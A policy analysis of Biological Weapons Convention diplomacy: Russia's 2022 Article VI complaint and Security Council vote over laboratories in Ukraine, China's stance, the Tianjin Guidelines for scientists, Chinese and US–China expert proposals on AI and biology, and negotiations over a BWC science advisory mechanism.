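Russia filed its Article VI complaint on 24 October 2022, saying the United States and Ukraine had not given the "necessary explanations", as quoted in UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine*. It attached a 310-page dossier and a draft resolution. Its evidence was the same as in September.

The resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States, to investigate and report by 30 November. It did not specify who would chair the commission, how the commission would gather evidence or whether it would visit Ukraine. Mexico said it was unrealistic to expect a report in 28 days. Several members asked for a precise mandate and working methods, partly because the first Article VI investigation would set a precedent. Russia apparently did not take up their suggestions.

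The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The ten elected members all abstained: Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. They had agreed on this beforehand to avoid showing divisions. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so Russia's would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto.

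Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said afterwards that Western countries had shown they thought the law did not apply to them. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the United States had voted against a text based on "disinformation, dishonesty, bad faith". The Las Vegas Sun reported both statements.

A serious investigation would have been difficult in any case. Ukraine would have had to let inspectors in, and some of the laboratories were under Russian occupation. Russian forces had held the sites and the documents for months, so nobody could have shown that the evidence was intact. The Secretary-General's Mechanism did not apply, because it covers only alleged use of a weapon, which Russia had not claimed.

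Still, the Western members could have offered a better-designed investigation as well as voting no. Russia would probably have refused it, but other governments would have learned something useful from the refusal. Instead, Zanders notes, France, Britain and the United States attacked Russia's motives in the Council debates and did not discuss the merits of an investigation. Russia could therefore go on saying that its opponents had blocked an inquiry.

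### China's support

China had taken up the subject before the invasion. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers issued their countries' first joint statement on the Convention. *China, Russia urge strengthening of BWC* (Liu, 2021) reports that they said the United States had more than 200 biological laboratories abroad that worked in an "opaque and nontransparent manner". The two governments said these activities threatened their national security. They asked the United States to report on its military biological work abroad and called for a verification protocol.

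In November 2021, China and Russia raised the matter again at the Convention's annual meeting, where the United States called their claims "truly appalling distortions of fact", according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022). Presidents Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated the concerns in Beijing on 4 February 2022, less than three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

At the September consultation, China submitted its own list of questions for the United States and was a leading supporter of Russia's call for further action, but it never said that the United States had broken the treaty. Lentzos describes its approach as a "deft use of implication rather than assertion". China explained its November vote by saying that the consultation had not fully answered Russia's questions, that the request for an investigation was therefore reasonable, and that a fair inquiry would help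 the Convention.

This is a coherent position for a government that wants verification, but it would be more convincing if China had also asked for a workable commission. The phrase "US laboratories" is also misleading, at least for Ukraine, where the laboratories were Ukrainian and the United States helped pay for them.

### The charge of politicisation

Russia's critics accuse it of spreading disinformation through procedures meant for honest disputes. Ireland told the September meeting that Russia was misusing the consultation to undermine disarmament agreements. Think Global Health warned that this could discredit the consultation mechanism for everyone. Russia replies that it used the treaty's procedures in a sensible order and got no real answers to what Vorontsov called its "legitimate questions".

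Russia is right that the procedures were lawful, but its claim that it got no answers is wrong. The United States and Ukraine gave technical presentations and filed detailed papers. Russia was free to find them unconvincing, but it behaved as though it had decided in advance. Zanders reports that on the first day of the resumed September session, Russia's delegation was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. Russia also kept raising new issues, so the other two countries could never finish answering. In May 2022, its ambassador had told the Security Council that the laboratories were one of the reasons for the invasion, which gave Russia a strong interest in never accepting an innocent explanation.

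The dispute damaged the Ninth Review Conference that December. Russia wanted the final document to stress the need for further investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. Other countries refused, and Russia blocked any mention of how the consultation and the Council vote had ended. The conference issued no final declaration reviewing how the treaty was working. In August 2023 Russia also submitted its questions to the Working Group and said it could call another Article V meeting whenever it had new evidence.

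The United States has made its own accusations in the State Department's annual compliance reports. Since 2021 these have assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of Articles I and II. They are less definite about China, stating that it had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, that the United States cannot tell whether China has eliminated it, and that some work at Chinese military medical institutions raises concerns. The public versions of the reports include little of the evidence.

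Both governments deny any breach. Vorontsov said in 2025 that Russia had "consistently implemented" all the Convention's provisions, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry says China has always met its obligations "in an earnest manner". The Soviet history makes the charge against Russia easier to believe, but outsiders can't verify it, just as they couldn't verify Russia's charge against Ukraine. Russia called a formal consultative meeting over the laboratories in Ukraine, but the United States has never called one over Russia or China.

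### What Russia proposes

Russia wants three changes arising from this dispute. The first would add a section on military biological activities abroad to the annual confidence-building reports. China backed the idea in the 2021 joint statement, and CBW Events reported that Russia was still pressing for it in the Working Group in August 2026.

There is a good case for this, since it would cost very little and the United States already describes many of its foreign projects in its reports on Article X. But Russia dismissed Ukraine's reports in 2022 because nobody had verified them, and it could dismiss an American one for the same reason. Governments would also have to decide whether "military" covers a survey of disease in children that a defence ministry funds.

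Secondly, Russia wants the Convention to have its own mechanism for investigating alleged violations. This would fill a gap, since Article VI barely describes how an investigation should work. But if Russia insisted that this mechanism also operate by consensus, an investigation would end without agreement, much as the September consultation did.

The third proposal is a review of the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Its rules date from 1989, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 1990. In 2023, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov asked Guterres to review them. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other states, including Iran, Algeria, Kazakhstan and Venezuela, made the same request, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

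The mechanism's rules probably do need updating, because they predate most of modern genetics, but its supporters worry about what else a review might change. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged attack, and he doesn't need the Security Council's permission, so no permanent member can veto the inquiry. The Convention has nothing like this. Lentzos (2019) explains in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* that Britain's 1969 draft would have sent complaints about use to the Secretary-General, but the final text sent them to the Council, where the great powers could protect themselves and their allies. A review could modernise the laboratory methods and leave the Secretary-General's independence alone, or it could give the Council a say. In 2025, Vorontsov called the current procedures outdated but didn't say which of them Russia would change.

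## The Tianjin Guidelines, China's AI proposals and the dispute over scientific advice

The Convention's ban depends on the purpose of laboratory work, and scientists usually know the purpose of their work long before an inspector could. China hopes to reach them through the Tianjin Guidelines, ten voluntary principles from 2021 for codes of conduct in the life sciences. In August 2026 the United States tried to delete the Guidelines from the Working Group's draft report, although its State Department had supported the project that produced them. In the same talks, states parties are designing a science advisory mechanism, a body of experts that would tell them about new developments. Its rules will largely determine whether these states learn of an advance in AI in time to react.

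### A Chinese proposal with American support

In 2006 states parties agreed to encourage codes of conduct for scientists. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a model code to the Eighth Review Conference in a paper drafted by Tianjin University's biosafety centre. In 2021 the centre developed the idea further with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific academies.

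The three organisations held two online workshops that spring, with over 20 participants from 15 countries, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. The same page lists the State Department's Office of Foreign Consequence Management as the project's supporter. The InterAcademy Partnership says the drafting as a whole drew comments from more than 20 countries on six continents.

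China and Pakistan then submitted the Guidelines to governments in September 2021, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (2021), and again in April 2022 with Brazil as a co-sponsor. They wanted the Ninth Review Conference to endorse the Guidelines, and states parties to share their experience of spreading them and report to the Tenth Review Conference. The Ninth Review Conference did not adopt either proposal.

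### The ten principles and an AI design tool

The full text appears in China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). In brief, the principles are:

1. Ethical standards: use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse.
2. Laws and norms: know and obey the rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. Responsible conduct: prevent the misuse of biological products, data, expertise and equipment.
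4. Research participants: protect the welfare of the people and animals studied.
5. Research process: look for risks at every stage and set up oversight to manage them.
6. Education: train staff regularly in ethics and the law.
7. Publication: weigh the benefits of releasing findings against the harm they might do.
8. Public engagement: explain the benefits and risks of biology and answer people's concerns.
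9. Institutions: research bodies, funders and regulators should watch for misuse.
10. International cooperation: share good practice and offer help against biological threats.

None of the principles mentions AI, but several apply to it. Suppose a virologist uses an AI design tool to alter the shell of a harmless virus so that it can carry a gene into a patient's cells before the immune system destroys it. Under the fifth principle, she should ask before she starts whether the same method could help a dangerous virus escape immunity, and her institute should have someone to review her answer. The third principle covers data, which would reasonably include the tool's designs and any model she trains. Under the seventh, she might publish the medical results but share the trained model only with researchers whose identity she has checked.

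The Tianjin Guidelines don't specify how much risk is too much or who could stop a scientist's work. They define "scientists" as people whose work includes biological science, including funders and project managers. That definition would probably cover a company that builds protein-design software but not the developers of a general-purpose chatbot, even if it answers questions about viruses.

### What a voluntary code can do

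Supporters cite the example of chemistry, where the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, commissioned the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 and major chemistry associations later built them into professional training. The InterAcademy Partnership partly credits the OPCW's backing for this success, and it wants the Convention's members to do the same for biology. A code costs little and can reach people a verification protocol would miss, such as the staff of a small company with no laboratory to declare. A technician who has thought about misuse is more likely to notice a strange request.

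But a code has little effect on someone who intends harm. Biopreparat's scientists worked in secret on government orders, and a promise to use biology peacefully would not have given them anyone to report to. Under several of the Tianjin Guidelines' principles, scientists need only "be aware" of something. The guidelines create no reporting channel or penalty, and nobody checks whether an institute follows them.

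The International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent the Tianjin Guidelines to its members. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), which deals with AI, cites them. China's Foreign Ministry sponsored an event about them at the 2022 Review Conference, according to Tianjin University. This shows that the text has circulated, but not that any laboratory has changed an experiment because of it. Much of the information comes from the organisations that wrote the Guidelines. They are probably good teaching material, but they cannot replace rules on who may buy synthetic DNA.

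### From "endorse" to "take note"

Governments have nevertheless argued over which verb to use when referring to the Guidelines. China and Pakistan had asked states parties to "endorse" them. In the BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, states would "welcome" them as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use. By August 2026 the verb had changed to "acknowledge".

On the first day of the August session, the United States proposed deleting the sentence. Iran preferred "take note", which implies no approval. China reminded delegates that an earlier version had said "endorse" and told them it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events paraphrased Russia as being "tangentially opposed" to the American position.

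CBW Events gives no reason for the American proposal. The United States may have objected to singling out one code among many, or to putting a Chinese city's name in a UN document, but both explanations are guesses. Deleting the passage on the Guidelines would make little practical difference, because another paragraph of the October draft already encouraged states to develop voluntary codes, and the passage no longer included a request to report on the Guidelines' use.

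The political damage could be greater. American and Chinese institutions wrote the non-binding Tianjin Guidelines together. If their governments can't agree to acknowledge them, they will find it much harder to agree on anything new about AI.

### Biology in China's AI proposals

China's main diplomatic text on AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), barely mentions biology, and its closest reference is to biodiversity. It proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. It also calls for joint action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI, and supports discussion of an international AI institution within the UN.

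The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is more detailed, with 13 points. It proposes risk assessments, emergency responses and ways of tracing AI services to prevent abuse. It lists health care and biodiversity among the fields AI could help, but contains nothing on biological weapons or biosecurity. In July 2026, several Chinese government departments issued another plan covering eight areas of international cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists the supply of data, access to computing power and open-source development among them.

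China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a domestic document published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, warns more directly that extremists or terrorists could use AI to gain the knowledge needed to make biological and other weapons. The framework is guidance for developers and others in the industry, not a law or an offer to other governments.

Chinese arms control officials make the same connection. Sun told a Convention workshop in October 2024 that AI, gene editing and other technologies lower the barrier to acquiring biological weapons. At the next workshop, in November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the convergence of AI with biotechnology brought benefits and new security risks. It complained in its *Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025) that the development of norms was "significantly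 lagging behind" technology. It then made four proposals, on cooperation, peaceful uses, fairer global governance and the authority of the UN and the Convention, none of them specifically about AI.

China's AI diplomacy and its work in the Convention are therefore not entirely separate. Its officials have warned about the danger, but their concrete proposals still treat the two subjects separately. Shen's October 2025 speech to the UN disarmament committee seems to fit this pattern, because it covered AI governance and military AI without mentioning biology. It is weak evidence, though, since the committee discusses biological weapons in a different debate.

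Both sets of proposals demand access to technology. The 2023 initiative opposes "unilateral coercive measures" and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and calls for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms. Sun also asked governments to avoid discriminatory export controls on biotechnology. Developing countries have good reason to support this, because a refused export licence can leave their laboratories without equipment.

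But an AI model that can design viruses is harder to control than a shipment of equipment. Once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot recall it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The 2025 plan calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities, but it does not address whether developers should withhold some biological capabilities.

### What American and Chinese experts have agreed

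The most specific US-Chinese text on AI and biology is unofficial. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the American non-profit NTI issued it in February 2026 after Track II talks, in which experts do not speak for their governments. NTI had already reported an earlier online dialogue in an account of its work with CACDA.

NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) concentrates on non-state actors. It makes seven requests of the international community, including:

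- joint assessments of emerging biological risks, AI among them
- technical guardrails against the misuse of AI in biology
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and of the customers who place them
- shared standards for overseeing research that has both peaceful and harmful uses
- national and international frameworks to guard against the risks of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which the statement says nobody should ever create.

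The request for mandatory screening goes well beyond the Tianjin Guidelines. A group that designs a virus on a computer still needs the genetic material, and many groups would have to order it. A supplier can refuse the order if its software recognises a dangerous sequence. AI could weaken this check by producing sequences that work like a known toxin but look different, so suppliers would have to keep improving their software. Suppliers in most countries would have to do this, or customers would go to the least careful supplier.

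The NTI and CACDA statement is not Chinese policy and commits neither the US nor the Chinese government to anything. Chinese officials probably do not find it objectionable, however, and CACDA has some access to them, since Sun listed it among the non-governmental and academic bodies joining government departments at his 2024 workshop. The best-known official understanding between the two countries on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The public record contains much less about government talks on AI and biology.

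### How the science advisory mechanism would work

Review conferences are too far apart to keep up with new science. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, called for a dedicated advisory body that would assess developments systematically. The Working Group's draft divides the job among three kinds of body:

- The Review Group would be the larger one. States parties would appoint its experts, who would meet in Geneva for four days a year. They would discuss topics set by the Review Conference and any others that states parties approve.
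- The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 experts, whose costs states parties would cover through their regular contributions. It would write the assessments and could meet online between its sessions in Geneva.
- Temporary working groups would each study one subject for a limited time. AI is an obvious candidate.

In February 2026 delegations were increasingly open to a plan for choosing the 25 experts. Governments would nominate candidates, and the mechanism's chair would turn the nominations into a single list for the Review Conference to accept as a package. CBW Events pointed out that somebody would have to appoint the chair before the mechanism existed. The OPCW's process is simpler because its director-general appoints the members of its scientific board.

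The experts are supposed to act as individuals. In August, delegations argued over whether the experts should declare conflicts of interest. Canada said such declarations were routine in science. Russia answered that the appointing government should be responsible, and that groundless accusations could be used to block an expert's work. India suggested voluntary declarations made in good faith. This is a practical problem for AI because the committee would want advice from the people who best understand the newest models, but many of them work for the companies that sell those models, so states would need to know who pays them.

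Delegations also disagreed about who should receive the reports. On 18 August, Russia argued that they should go to the Review Conference, citing Article XII, which provides for that conference to consider new science. Britain replied that an advisory body that "saves up five annual reports" would lose much of its value, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Singapore, Germany and others also wanted yearly reporting. The next day, a small group chaired by Pakistan found a compromise in which the Review Group would report to states parties every year and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

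### Why consensus matters for AI

Some delegations wanted the mechanism's experts to report by consensus, but annual reports will be of limited use if one objection can remove their substance. In August, the chair set aside the whole question of consensus so that other work could continue.

If a company released an AI model in 2028 that was much better than its predecessors at designing viruses, the mechanism's chair might propose a temporary working group. Under one option in the February draft, the group would go ahead unless a state party objected in writing. Some delegations wanted to allow only a Review Conference to create such groups, which could mean waiting until 2032. Once approved, the group would normally need 60 days' notice to meet, though its members could agree to start sooner.

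The experts would then have to judge how much laboratory skill the model replaces. They might reasonably disagree, because a design that looks impressive on a computer may fail in a living cell. If the report required consensus, a single expert could remove the main finding, perhaps leaving only a statement that AI offers opportunities and risks. Many of the delegations that favoured consensus accepted a report that would instead set out each view, so governments could see where the experts differed.

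Consensus has one advantage, which is that a government would struggle to dismiss a finding that its own expert had signed. The UN's climate panel asks governments to approve its summaries line by line, and this gives the summaries considerable authority, but each round of reports takes years, which is too slow for AI. In 2026 NTI published a winter and a spring survey of AI and biology, and the spring survey already reported better protein-design tools and coding agents that make computational biology easier. Governments may reasonably insist on consensus before they accept new obligations, but scientists describing what a model can do should be free to disagree in print.

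Another weakness of the draft is that each Review Conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism. Delegations accepted this in August, leaving open only whether to add the words "by consensus". Review Conferences usually decide by consensus anyway, so one government that disliked the experts' reports might be able to end them by blocking renewal.

### Where Russia and China stand

Russia, which calls the body a Scientific Advisory Committee, has taken an active part in designing it. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the working papers that delegations cited most often in the August 2023 debate on scientific advice came from Russia, Britain and Iran. Russia's amendments of August 2026 would have kept the experts' advice tied to the Review Conference and left the governments that appointed the experts to deal with any conflicts of interest.

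Russia also used the mechanism as leverage on 18 August, refusing to confirm provisions on the body's leadership, topics and replacement members until others accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the draft. The chair told the Russian delegate, "I think that your delegation is the only one." Russia did agree to several other paragraphs that afternoon, and its proposal on where the experts should meet settled one small dispute.

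There is little evidence of Russia's views on AI and biology. The Kremlin praised Trump's plan for AI verification, but that plan was about detecting weapons programmes, not about people using AI to make weapons. Russia's recorded interventions on the advisory body in August were about procedure. This limited record does not show that Russia has no concerns or no policy.

China was more accommodating in the same meeting. It supported fair geographical representation among the experts, said it could accept either version of the language on gender, and helped move the text on meetings to a better place. It did not say in these brief remarks whether it wants the experts to report by consensus, but its positions elsewhere suggest that it might. China favoured "consensus-based decision-making" in its 2023 AI initiative, and Shen told the UN in October 2025 that a new body on cybersecurity should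 allow "no exception" to consensus. Weeks later, the Foreign Ministry complained that norms could not keep up with technology, but they would fall further behind if China applied Shen's rule to scientific advice.
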